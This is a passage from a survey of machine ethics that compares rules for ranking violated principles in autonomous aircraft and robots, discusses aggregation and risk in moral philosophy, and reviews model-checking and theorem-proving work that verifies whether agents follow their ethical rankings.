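Limarga and colleagues doubt that ethics requires Consistency Preservation. In social choice theory, some option has to win, but in an ethical dilemma every plan may be impermissible. Dennis and colleagues designed their aircraft agent on the opposite assumption. The two views are compatible if permission and ranking are separate questions. A machine could report that every plan is impermissible and still follow the least bad one. The report would also be useful during development, where Drechsler and Plump suggest feeding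 cases with no admissible action back into training.

Researchers disagree about whether a rule should be complete. Dubois and colleagues favour the complete version of their rule because it is decisive and practical. They also point out that a random choice makes sense in a tie but not in a gap, where any choice leaves a reason for regret. On this view, a complete ranking may hide a difficulty that the people responsible for the machine ought to know about.

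Non-dictatorship can be too strict a condition even when the voters are people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Arrow's theorem gives the example of Zelig, who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig is always on the winning side and so counts as a dictator, although he only follows others. Similarly, if a policy has three principles and every plan violates the first two together or not at all, each of those two is a dictator under the counting rule, although the designers gave neither priority and only wrote nearly the same principle twice.

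The same article finds surprisingly little argument for independence of irrelevant alternatives, given how long economists have discussed it. One objection is that it excludes seemingly relevant information. In the 2000 US presidential election, for example, it would require the comparison between Bush and Gore to ignore how voters ranked Nader, another candidate. The case for the condition is stronger for a machine whose planner proposes different plans each time, because the ranking of two landing sites should not depend on whether the planner happens to find a third.

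Independence of shared violations excludes interactions between principles. Suppose an aircraft should keep in radio contact and keep its transponder on, so that controllers know where it is. Losing one of these is less serious than damaging the aircraft if the other still works. If the radio has already failed, however, switching off the transponder may be worse than the damage. A rule that ignores shared violations cannot reverse the order in this way. Dubois and colleagues mention numerical models that allow for such interactions, but these need a judgement about groups of principles as well as single ones. The designers could instead add a principle that controllers must always be able to locate the aircraft, which a plan violates only if both systems are off. Independence is then reasonable if the designers have thought of every combination that matters.

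## Can many minor violations outweigh a grave one?

Strict priority, rank-by-rank counting and the worst-violation rule all place a plan with one grave violation below a plan with any number of lesser ones. Under the counting rule and many weighted sums, enough lesser violations can outweigh a grave one. Choosing between these methods requires a moral judgment about whether many small harms can together be worse than a large one.

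### The arguments on each side

Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, quotes an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, no matter how many millions are watching. No viewer would lose more than fifteen minutes of football, and nobody experiences the combined loss. Jones can therefore object that waiting would harm him far more than a rescue would harm anyone else. Someone hit by an aircraft that was avoiding runway lights could object similarly.

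The best practical argument for adding up harms comes from ordinary risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that people often accept a slightly higher risk of a fatal accident to save half an hour, for example by cycling to a shop instead of walking. Letting people impose similar risks on others, for example by driving on residential streets, gives many people a small benefit but almost certainly causes a few deaths. If no amount of convenience could outweigh a death, it would be hard to justify allowing this. Some philosophers who share Scanlon's approach reply that each person could accept the rule in advance, because their own risk is tiny. Others judge the rule by what happens to the people it harms, so they still find it hard to justify.

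A more theoretical argument relies on transitivity. Suppose we rank harms from a bruise to a death in many small steps. At each step, it seems plausible that enough of the milder harms are worse than one slightly graver harm. By transitivity, enough bruises are then worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to find a step where no number of the milder harms outweighs one graver harm, or give up transitivity, as some proposals that Sakamoto cites do.

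Under severity ranks, no number of violations at one rank can outweigh a single violation at the next more severe rank. This is easy to defend when it makes a collision with a person worse than any amount of damage to runway lights. It is harder to defend between ranks 3 and 4 in the low-fuel case, where damaging one piece of critical infrastructure counts as worse than colliding with any number of objects on the ground.

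### A conflict between two moderate principles

A designer might hope to accept the sensible part of each view. Sakamoto proves that this is difficult, using distributions of welfare among people and three conditions:

- **Minimal non-aggregation.** A large enough gain for the worst-off person, if that person is poor, justifies a small loss for any number of rich people.
- **Quantitative aggregation.** A large enough gain for each member of a group of some fixed size justifies a small loss for one person.
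- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone is better off under one option, that option is better.

No transitive ranking satisfies all three, even if it leaves some options unranked. A simplified version of the proof uses only one poor person and 33 rich ones. Suppose raising the poor person's welfare by 5 justifies a loss of 1 for every rich person, and a gain of 3 for each of three people justifies a loss of 2 for one.

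| Stage | Poor person | Each rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 |
| After four trades that help the poor person | 30 | 96 |
| After eleven trades that each help a different three rich people | 8 | 99 |

Each trade leads to an outcome at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity the last outcome is at least as good as the first. But everyone is worse off in the last outcome, so by weak Pareto it is worse.

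Rank-by-rank counting avoids the contradiction by rejecting aggregation between ranks, so no number of lesser violations can outweigh a graver one. Sakamoto also shows that a seemingly modest objection to aggregation can lead to an extreme rule. Strong non-aggregation requires that, for any gain to a worse-off person, there is some smaller loss that any number of better-off people should each bear to provide it, as long as they stay better off. Combined with anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance (copying the whole population does not change how two options rank), this condition permits only leximin.

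Copying a population can show that a rule permitting small losses also permits large ones. Suppose a gain of 1 for a worse-off person justifies a loss of 0.01 for everyone better off. Now suppose we combine 5,000 copies of a population with one such person, and help the worst-off person in each copy in turn. Every better-off person loses 0.01 each time, or 50 in total. By replication invariance, the same trade must be acceptable in the original population, where one person gains 1 and everyone else loses 50. Unlike Hammond's proof, this derivation does not assume that a worse-off person's small gain outweighs a better-off person's large loss.

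### A compromise with a threshold

Sakamoto's compromise gives up replication invariance and weakens the aggregation condition. A small loss for one person is now acceptable if a large enough *share* of the population gains enough. One ranking that satisfies both this condition and minimal non-aggregation gives each option the score

λ × (sum of uᵢ − θ for everyone below θ) + (1 − λ) × (average welfare),

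where uᵢ is a person's welfare, θ is a poverty threshold and λ is a weight between 0 and 1, which may depend on the size of the population. The first part is a total, so one poor person's gain counts in full however large the population is. The second part is an average, so a loss of 1 for everyone else can never lower it by more than 1.

Suppose λ is 0.2. If one person below the threshold gains 10 and everyone else loses 1, the first part of the score rises by 2 and the second falls by less than 0.8. If that person loses 1 and half of a large population gains 10, the first part falls by 0.2 and the second rises by about 4. The total score rises in both cases, so a trivial loss to either the poor person or the majority does not block a much larger gain to the other.

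However, the verdict can change with the size of the population. Suppose that in a population of ten, one person is below the threshold and loses 1, while the other nine gain 1. The score changes by −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.44, which is an improvement. In ten copies of this population, ten people below the threshold lose 1 each, and the average still rises by 0.8. The score now changes by −2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = −1.36, so the outcome is worse.

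Under the compromise, sacrificing one person can also raise the score. In Sakamoto's example of a nation called Omelas, the threshold is 0 and λ is again 0.2. If one person's welfare falls from 0 to −100 while everyone else's rises from 100 to 200, the score rises from about 80 to about 140. Sakamoto suggests limiting how much high welfare can add to the score, but then large gains for people already well off count for almost nothing.

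### How people weigh pros and cons

Bonnefon, Dubois and colleagues (2008), in *Qualitative Heuristics for Balancing the Pros and Cons*, studied how people make such comparisons when they know which considerations matter more but not by how much. They gave 62 adults 33 choices between trades of stamps from an imaginary country. Four stamps were rare and four were common, and none had a price. Participants could choose either trade, say they were indifferent and would accept a random choice, or say they could not decide and would not accept a random choice.

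| First trade | Second trade | Chose first | Chose second | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose one rare stamp | Lose four common stamps | 17% | 80% | 3% |
| Lose two rare stamps | Lose one rare and four common stamps | 7% | 76% | 17% |
| Lose one rare stamp | Lose another rare stamp and a common one | 83% | 7% | 7% |
| Gain one rare stamp and lose two | Gain four common stamps and lose one rare stamp | 7% | 45% | 45% |

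The researchers compared the answers with the predictions of eight decision procedures. The most accurate was "levelwise tallying". It subtracts the number of cons from the number of pros at the highest level of importance, and moves down a level only if the results are equal. When there are only cons, this is the same as rank-by-rank counting.

The first two choices are evidence against the counting rule, under which people would give up one rare stamp in the first case and two in the second. The third is evidence against the worst-violation rule, under which the trades would tie. Dubois and colleagues report that people very rarely disagree when the strongest arguments support one side, although 17% did so in the first choice. Levelwise tallying selects the second trade in the last row, but as many participants refused to decide as agreed with that result.

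These results support rank-by-rank counting as a description of how people choose, but only for small numbers. No participant had to give up more than four common stamps to keep a rare one, so the experiment doesn't show whether 400 would have been too many. Losing a stamp also harms only its owner, and people may weigh injuries differently.

### Ten people and one person

Counting violated principles also leaves out how badly a plan violates each one. In Ethan, landing among ten people violates "do not collide with people" once, and so does landing beside one person. If the plans are otherwise alike, they tie. If landing beside the one person would also damage the aircraft, that plan's violation set is {5,2,1} and the other's is {5,2}, so the agent lands among the ten.

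Designers could count something other than principles, but they would have to choose carefully. For example, three landings might each violate only the principle against colliding with people. Landing A kills one person, landing B injures twelve people in a single collision, and landing C injures two people in separate collisions.

| What the program compares | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Principles violated | All three tie |
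| Number of collisions | A and B tie; C last |
| Number of people hit | A, then C, then B |
| Total harm, with 10 for an injury and 100 for a death | C (20), then A (100), then B (120) |
| Deaths first, then injuries | C, then B, then A |

Counting collisions makes C the worst landing because the aircraft hits its two victims separately. Counting people makes killing one person better than injuring two. The last two rows match on C but differ on whether twelve injuries outweigh a death, so the original dispute also arises within a single principle. The harm scores come from *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025). The paper objects that such scores make ten injuries equal to a death, which does not match intuition.

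Finer measurement also makes the highest principle decisive in more cases, as it would in Bremner and colleagues' governor if its thresholds were removed. If the program counts people, it chooses a landing that hits nine people over one that hits ten, regardless of the damage to infrastructure.

### What a chance of violation counts as

In practice, a planner can seldom say for certain whether a landing will hit somebody. Suppose it offers three sites:

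- **Lake.** There is no chance of hitting a person, but the landing will damage critical infrastructure (rank 4) and the aircraft (rank 1).
- **Road.** The chance of hitting a person (rank 5) is one in a billion, and the landing will damage the aircraft (rank 1).
- **Field.** The chance of hitting a person is 90%, and there will be no other damage.

The choice depends on how the program treats these chances:

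| When a plan violates the top principle | All three sites open | Lake closed |
|---|---|---|
| If there is any chance of a collision | Lake | Field |
| Only if a collision is certain | Field | Field |
| If the chance exceeds 1% | Road | Road |
| No yes-or-no label; the program compares the exact chances | Lake | Road |

If any chance of a violation counts as a violation, the top principle rules out every plan that carries any risk. The aircraft damages critical infrastructure to avoid a risk of one in a billion. But once the lake is closed, both remaining sites violate the principle, so it no longer distinguishes them. The aircraft then chooses the 90% risk to avoid damaging itself. If only certain violations count, the principle hardly ever applies. If the aircraft compares exact chances, it avoids the field, but a difference of one in a billion still overrides everything else.

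Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that risk is a problem for every theory on which some reasons always outweigh others. If it is always wrong to break a promise, and any chance of breaking one counts, then every action is wrong, because any action might break a forgotten promise. If only certain violations count, the prohibition has almost no practical effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes comparing the probabilities exactly as "implausibly fanatical", because it minimises the chance of a violation whatever else is lost.

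### Thresholds and repeated risks

A threshold, such as the 1% in the table, seems the natural answer, though any particular figure looks arbitrary. Smith and Jackson (2006) raise a more serious objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Two skiers are each about to cause an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. The moral theory in question permits killing a deliberate attacker to save others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers them innocently.

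Suppose each of two skiers has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, and the threshold is 5%. The theory then permits shooting either skier, but it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. Applying the threshold to each shot separately would permit shooting both with two bullets but forbid shooting both with one, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

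The problem is much larger for machines that repeat the same decision. If every manoeuvre in a fleet of cars carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of collision, ten million manoeuvres will almost certainly include at least one. A limit on the total risk would eventually stop the fleet. Huemer makes a similar point about criminal courts, which will punish some innocent people if they hear enough cases, however cautious they are. If each juror had to stay below a limit on total risk, the proof needed to convict would depend on which trials the jurors had sat on before.

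Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that the threshold should apply to the risk for each individual. Shooting both skiers is then permissible, because neither has more than a 4% chance of being an innocent victim. Huemer objects that this rule rewards spreading a risk over many people. In his example, a soldier can end a war in three ways, and the threshold is 10%:

- Shoot one person, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
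- Bomb a building with 500 people inside. There is a 10% chance that they are all innocent and a 90% chance that they are all combatants.
- Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants.

The rule forbids only the first case, because no one's risk exceeds 10% in the other two. Following it therefore means choosing the certain death of a million innocent people over a small chance of killing one.

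### Finite weights under risk

Huemer prefers to give every reason a finite weight. If a violation that is sure to occur has weight W, one with probability p has weight p × W, and a large enough benefit can outweigh either. This handles repeated risks consistently, but it requires rejecting the claim that no number of lesser wrongs can outweigh a grave one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to keep part of that claim. Suppose the value of saving lives can never exceed 100, however many lives are at stake, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Then no number of lives saved justifies an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough lives can justify up to a 10% risk of killing one. The drawback is that saving many more lives adds almost nothing once the value of the lives saved is close to 100.

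If an ethical policy's principles are yes-or-no, a plan can violate each lesser principle only once, which limits how much minor violations can add up. Weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 reproduce strict priority when violations are certain, because each weight exceeds the sum of the smaller ones. Under risk, these weights permit far more than most designers would want. Certain violations of the four lesser principles have a total weight of 15, so the machine would accept almost a 94% chance (15/16) of hitting a person to avoid them. To keep that chance below 1%, the weight on hitting a person would have to exceed 1,500. The severity ranks are the same with either weight, so a designer cannot use them to choose between the two.

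### Slack and its cost

Another way to stop tiny differences from deciding everything is to allow some slack, so that two plans tie on a principle if their values are close enough. Suppose the program ignores differences of less than one percentage point in the chance of hitting a person:

| Plan | Chance of hitting a person | Other violations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | Critical infrastructure (rank 4) |
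| B | 1.3% | Own aircraft (rank 1) |
| C | 2.1% | None |

This creates a cycle, as small differences in distance do in Bremner and colleagues' governor. B ranks above A and C ranks above B on the lower principles, but A ranks above C because it is less likely to hit a person.

The program could instead find the lowest chance available, discard every plan more than one point above it, and compare the rest on the lower principles. It would then discard C and choose B. But if A were unavailable, C would be within one point of the lowest chance and would win. The choice between B and C therefore depends on whether A is available, even though the machine doesn't choose A in either case. Rounding each chance down to a whole percentage point keeps the ranking transitive, but a difference of one in a billion can still decide the choice if it crosses a rounding boundary.

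Some philosophers would ignore very small chances. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance about risk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lee-Stronach combines strict priority with neglect of small probabilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, replies that ignoring extremely remote possibilities seriously harms rational decision-making. One difficulty is that the result can depend on how the possibilities are divided. A program that ignores chances below 1% would count a 2% chance of hitting someone on a road, but might ignore the same danger if the planner reported it as a 0.5% chance on each of four stretches.

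### Looking back from each outcome

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach, based on philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's work. For each possible outcome of a decision, the machine checks whether the decision would, looking back, be a mistake given the information available at the time. Suppose someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. They can defend tossing the coin even if they lose, because the chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple, but if they take the apple, they have to admit they passed up that chance.

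For each outcome of each action, the program creates an argument that the action was acceptable. An argument for one action defeats an argument for another if the second outcome violates a moral principle that the first does not, and the second action was more likely to violate it. For utilitarianism, the program compares outcomes by utility and actions by expected utility. It then selects the action whose undefeated outcomes have the greatest total probability.

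Kolker and colleagues tested the program on a university library system. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system can infer from other students' loans which book is useful. If it recommends the book, it misuses those students' data, and there is a 5% chance that they find out. The student has a 60% chance of using the recommended book, and using it raises the chance of passing from 30% to 70%. The recommendation therefore increases the student's overall chance of passing from 30% to 54%.

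| What the program considers | Choice |
|---|---|
| A pass is worth 1 | Recommend |
| A pass is worth 1 and discovery −1 | Recommend |
| A pass is worth 1 and discovery −5 | Do not recommend |
| Discovery is immeasurably worse than failing | Do not recommend |
| A pass is worth 1, and a rule forbids misusing data | Do not recommend |

In the third row, the expected utility of recommending is 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below the 0.30 for not recommending. In the last row, recommending is certain to break the rule, so none of its outcomes is defensible. Not recommending is indefensible only if the student fails, so it has a 30% chance of an undefeated outcome and ranks higher.

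The fourth row still has the problem of strict priority, because the program would withhold the recommendation even if the chance of discovery were one in a billion. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that their higher classes of utility take precedence however small the probability. They concede that there is much less reason to give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a small chance of a holiday than to give up one apple for an even chance of one.

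### Planning with several moral theories

The 2025 paper extends this method to sequences of actions using a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. The "multi-moral" version adds a set of moral theories and a weak lexicographic order, which ranks the theories by priority but allows ties. The planner first discards any policy if another is at least as good under every theory and better under at least one. It then compares the remaining policies by looking back from their outcomes. An objection to a policy based on one theory has no effect if that policy is better than the alternative under a higher-ranked theory.

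In the main example, Hal will probably die without insulin and can steal some from Carla, a diabetic who may need it herself. In a small, two-hour version, Hal has an 84% chance of dying if he waits. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. If each death has a utility of −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has one of −8.4.

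Hal steals if utilitarianism ranks above an absolute ban on stealing, and waits if the order is reversed. If they rank equally, each policy's "non-acceptability" score adds up the probabilities of outcomes that are objectionable under a theory. Waiting scores 0.84 because the outcomes in which Hal dies are objectionable under utilitarianism. Stealing scores 1 because all of its outcomes are objectionable under the ban. Hal therefore waits, since waiting has the lower score.

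Kolker and colleagues also tested a longer version with ten-minute steps, in which Hal may be caught on the way and can leave money for Carla. One theory now considers only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

| Ranking of the theories | Choice | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal above Carla | Steal | 0 |
| Carla above Hal | Wait | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and the ban on stealing equal | Steal | 0.237 |

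Adding the ban raises the score by only 0.128, which matches the chance that Hal survives two steps (0.4 × 0.4) and isn't caught (0.8). In the small version, stealing was certain to succeed, so the ban added 1. The ban apparently counts for less when Hal is likely to die or be arrested before he can steal, even though his intention is the same.

The planner solved each version of this problem in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. Kolker and colleagues expect the solving time to grow exponentially with problem size, and they recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

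Looking back from the outcomes helps only when theories rank equally. When Carla ranks first, Hal has to stay home and will probably die, because taking the insulin would put Carla at some risk. The size of that risk makes no difference, since the planner checks only which policy is better under the higher-ranked theory.

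## What verification proves about a ranking

Once designers have chosen a decision rule and a policy, formal methods can check whether the program follows the order they wrote. They can also check whether that order leads to acceptable choices in cases where people agree on the answer, provided somebody has specified which choices are acceptable. No proof can show that the order is right, because a proof takes the policy as given.

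Dennis and Fisher compare the first two questions to the traditional distinction between verification and validation. Verification checks whether engineers built the system correctly, and validation checks whether it was the right system to build.

In the brake failure example, a program that used the reversed ranks in the published code would hit the manned aircraft, but a model checker would still confirm that it had followed its policy. Validation would reveal the mistake, because an engineer could require that the aircraft never continue straight on while it can still turn left. Neither check could establish whether hitting a person on the ground is less serious than hitting a manned aircraft, as the intended policy assumes.

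### Four properties of the erratic intruder

In 2013 Dennis and colleagues applied model checking to the scenario in which an intruder aircraft keeps matching the unmanned aircraft's manoeuvres. They wrote the planner's outputs by hand: a left turn with the violation set {2}, a return to base with {4}, and an emergency landing with {4,3,2}. In the model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so the checker explored every order in which the agent might attempt the plans. The agent's beliefs recorded which plans were available, which it had tried, and which principles its current plan violated.

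Dennis and colleagues proved four properties, one for each principle:

| If the chosen plan violates | Every untried plan violates at least one of |
|---|---|
| Turn-right rule (rank 2) | All four principles |
| 500-foot rule (rank 2) | 500-foot rule, objects on the ground, aircraft |
| Do not collide with objects on the ground (rank 3) | Objects on the ground, aircraft |
| Do not collide with aircraft (rank 4) | Aircraft |

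Each proof took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer and explored 54 states.

Together, the properties establish that if the agent violates a principle, every untried plan violates one at least as grave. The worst-violation rule requires this, but rank-by-rank counting requires more. If a faulty agent tried the emergency landing before the return to base, all four properties would still hold because both plans risk a collision with an aircraft, even though the landing violates two further principles. Of the six orders in which the agent could try the three plans, both that begin with the left turn satisfy the properties.

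The properties do not test the number of violations either. Suppose the planner offered only two plans, one that broke the 500-foot rule and one that broke both that rule and the turn-right rule. An agent that chose the second plan would satisfy all four properties.

The properties are stricter than the policy in one respect. The turn-right rule and the 500-foot rule share a rank, so an agent may break either one to avoid breaking the other. But the second property would fail if the agent broke only the 500-foot rule while an untried plan broke only the turn-right rule. That case doesn't arise here, because no plan breaks only the 500-foot rule.

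### A property for the whole order

A check of rank-by-rank counting needs the following property for every pair of plans p and q:

□(B selected(p) ∧ B untried(q) → ¬better(q, p))

Here □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes", while better(q, p) means that q ranks above p under rank-by-rank counting. In the intruder scenario, the property holds only if the agent never chooses the emergency landing before trying the return to base, and never chooses either of them before trying the left turn. Only one of the six possible orders of these three options satisfies it.

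Dennis and colleagues write that more properties like their four could establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option. They call the work preliminary and acknowledge that having to add beliefs to the agent purely for verification is a drawback, because beliefs can affect how a program runs.

Even the stronger property would cover only three violation sets in this scenario. To test the rule itself, the checker would have to vary the labels. With four principles and three plans, there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to label the plans.

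The 2016 journal article checked a version of the low-fuel case. According to Dennis and Fisher's summary, the policy ranked four principles, which protected, from most to least important, people, animals, the aircraft and property. The planner could offer any combination of four landing sites. Landing in an empty field violated no principle, landing on a public road or in a field with power lines violated the property principle, and landing in a field with people violated the one on people. The checker confirmed, for example, that the aircraft landed on the road only if no empty field was available.

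This check does not test the tie-breaks either. Each site violates at most one principle, so the worst-violation rule, strict priority and rank-by-rank counting all rank the sites the same way. Dennis and Fisher present the check as a test of whether the designers chose the right principles and order, which is validation.

### Checking every combination of labels

Bremner and colleagues did vary the labels when they verified their robot governor, which gives strict priority to Asimov's laws. For each law and each pair of tasks, the model supplied one of three results: the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. The checker then examined all the combinations. In words, the three properties are:

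- **First law.** No alternative is better for the human's safety than the chosen task.
- **Second law.** If an alternative is better for obedience, the chosen task is better for the human's safety.
- **Third law.** If an alternative is better for the robot's safety, the chosen task is better for obedience or for the human's safety.

These properties exactly express strict priority among the three laws. They rule out every case in which an alternative is better than the chosen task under the first law on which the two differ. They leave out only the governor's last tie-breaks, based on walking distance and waiting time.

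The printed formulas do not all match these descriptions. Those for the first and second laws require opposite readings of the same symbol, and in the formula for the third law, the human's safety and the robot's safety are swapped. These are probably misprints, since the explanations are clear. But a proof covers only the formula given to the checker, so somebody has to review the formulas too.

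| | Two tasks | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| States in the model | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |
| First law | 43 seconds | 64 hours |
| Second law | 48 seconds | 73 hours |
| Third law | 52 seconds | 76 hours |

The times rise so steeply because adding a third task raises the number of pairs from one to three. The number of ways the tasks can compare under the three laws then rises from 3³ = 27 to 3⁹ = 19,683. Bremner and colleagues stopped their first attempt with three tasks after a week.

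Bremner and colleagues also tried to prove that the governor always selects a task eventually, but the checker quickly found a counterexample. The model set the result of each comparison between two tasks independently, so the first task could beat the second, the second the third, and the third the first. In that case there is no best task, so the governor selects nothing. The researchers then assumed that all the comparisons were transitive, which reduced the search enough to prove all four properties for three tasks.

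The results for three tasks therefore depend on that assumption. Bremner and colleagues informally prove it for their own comparisons, but a governor that ignored small differences in distance would violate it. They also describe a method for turning such assumptions into a monitor that can detect when a robot operates outside the verified conditions.

Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the governor's planner adds three in an emergency. But in the rescue trials, the governor compared five tasks, the three new ones and the two original ones. The result probably extends to five, since the governor compares tasks in pairs, but the checker did not prove this. The checker also examined a model that a program had generated from the governor's Python code, not the code itself.

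*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) had earlier applied the same approach to a "consequence engine", which simulates a robot's possible actions and discards the ethically worse ones. The engine combines strict priority with weights. It first keeps the actions whose outcomes for humans have the lowest total severity, then, among those, the actions with the lowest total for the robot.

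The checker gave the engine four actions. Each could have any combination of four outcomes: a human falling into a hole, a human colliding, the robot falling into a hole, or the robot colliding, which makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases. In all of them, if the engine selected an action that led to a human falling into the hole, every other action did too. Like the 2013 properties, this property covers only the worst outcome. An engine would still satisfy it if it let a human both collide and fall when another action led only to the fall.

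### Proof obligations from ordered rules

A theorem prover can avoid this growth in the number of cases, because it derives a property by logical steps instead of searching through states. Mermet and Simon (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, translate a ranking into properties that a theorem prover can handle. Each of their moral rules states which values a variable may have in a given situation. A separate "ethical rule" ranks the moral rules, and the ranking can change with the circumstances. For two moral rules, the agent must satisfy three kinds of condition:

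1. When the higher rule applies, the agent obeys it.
2. When only the lower rule applies, the agent obeys that one.
3. When both apply and some value satisfies both, the agent chooses such a value.

These conditions amount to strict priority between two yes-or-no principles, although none of them mentions a rank.

In one example, an agent has to tell A why it cannot attend a meeting. The reason is one of four: it is seeing A's wife, it is ill, A organises meetings badly, or it has crashed a car that B lent it. Hearing that the agent is seeing A's wife or that A organises meetings badly would hurt A. The rule against hurtful answers ranks above the rule against lying, so the agent must give the true reason if it is illness or the crash, and otherwise must lie by giving one of those two. An engineer can then try to prove that the agent's program always meets these conditions.

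The first condition has no exception for cases where the agent cannot obey the higher rule, so even an unavoidable breach counts as a violation. If every landing site had people on it, an aircraft could not satisfy the condition, and the proof would fail however well the aircraft chose among the sites. A failed proof is also hard to interpret, because no program can settle every question in first-order logic, the language of these conditions. The agent may violate the condition, or the prover may have missed a proof that exists.

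The third difficulty concerns longer rankings. Mermet and Simon work out the conditions only for two rules and expect the principle to extend to more, but applying the third condition to each pair would not work. Suppose one rule permits a traffic light to be green or orange, the next permits orange or red, and the last permits green or red. Each pair of rules shares one colour, so the conditions would require the light to be orange, red and green at once. Strict priority selects orange, which satisfies the two higher rules. *Formal verification of moral values in MAS*, a later paper by Bonnet, Mermet and Simon, derives the conditions from moral rules ordered by a system of values.

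### Testing the order against known cases

A proof that a program follows its policy does not guarantee acceptable decisions, even if the people affected have read the policy and approved it. In Dennis and Fisher's counterexample, a smart home would not evacuate people from a fire in the dark because the principle of double effect ruled out turning on the lights as a bad means to a good end.

Under the home's causal rules, people can see if it is daytime or the lights are on. They leave if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see, and they are safe if they leave. The program tests whether one event is a means to another by removing the first and recalculating the rest. At night, people could not see without the lights, so they would not leave and would not be safe. The lights are therefore a means to safety. By day, people can see without the lights, so this conflict does not arise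 and a daytime demonstration would not have revealed it.

Dennis and Fisher report that the system's developers could not agree on a remedy. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate effect of having the lights on. That effect would still be bad, but people's safety would no longer depend on it.

The published example also breaks another condition of the principle, a problem Dennis and Fisher do not discuss. The principle forbids any action with a bad intended consequence, but the example lists having the lights on, valued at −1, as an intended consequence of switching them on. The principle would therefore never allow the home to switch on a light.

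The developers missed the problem, although they understood the program far better than most stakeholders would. Dennis and Fisher did not test whether stakeholders would have noticed it, but the developers' oversight is good evidence that approval is not enough. A scenario check is better suited to finding such faults. For example, Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the home evacuates people in every fire, whatever the time of day or other background facts.

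A ranking can also lead to bad results when the program follows it perfectly. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield placed their consequence engine in a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved for each human that if the robot believed that person was in danger and had a safe path to them, that person never fell in. It could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the human.

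The researchers then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The first human never fell, but the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. The robot's first move caused these falls. Neither human was in danger yet, so the engine allowed any safe square, and the robot chose the one closest to its goal. That put the hole between the robot and the second human. The engine looked only one action ahead, so it could not predict the resulting danger.

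Experiments with physical robots produced very different results from the model. Other robots stood in for two humans in danger, and the rescuing robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. In the model, at least one human always survived, and both survived about 28% of the time. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their crude grid, in which the robot can reach any square in one step. The model's probabilities are exact for the grid but predict the physical robot's performance poorly. The researchers checked the engine separately, so the proof that it follows its order does not depend on the grid.

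### Recent work and its treatment of priorities

Most of the checks from 2025 and 2026 do not involve a ranking. In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya T.V. and Rao (2025) combine deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, with operators for time. They write ethical requirements for two systems, a loan-approval predictor and COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They then use Z3, an automated theorem prover, to check the requirements against records of past decisions. COMPAS failed three of its five requirements.

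This method does not handle priorities among requirements. A system counts as ethical only if it meets every requirement, so two systems that each fail one count as equally unethical, whichever requirements they fail.

The COMPAS results also depend on how the researchers translated the data. One requirement is meant to ensure that COMPAS does not use race to assess people. The researchers counted people as having a sensitive attribute if their records list them as African-American, and as assessed if the data show that they reoffended. The requirement then fails if even one person of another race did not reoffend, so its failure is not evidence of how COMPAS uses race.

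*Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) labels actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Its program builds a model of an unmanned aircraft taxiing towards take-off, then replaces every transition that involves a forbidden action, such as turning into an obstacle, with a loop that keeps the aircraft where it is. A model checker ran six queries on models with 3 to 40 obstacles, and each query took between 41 and 116 milliseconds.

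Their method has no priorities either. Like the military governor's null response, the loop works only if staying put is acceptable. The questions are also easier than those about a ranking. One is whether some path leads to take-off, and a yes shows that an acceptable route exists but not that the aircraft will take it. According to Drechsler and Plump, Ghosh and Smith's 2026 work on model abstractions uses the same three categories and also covers changing contexts and several agents.

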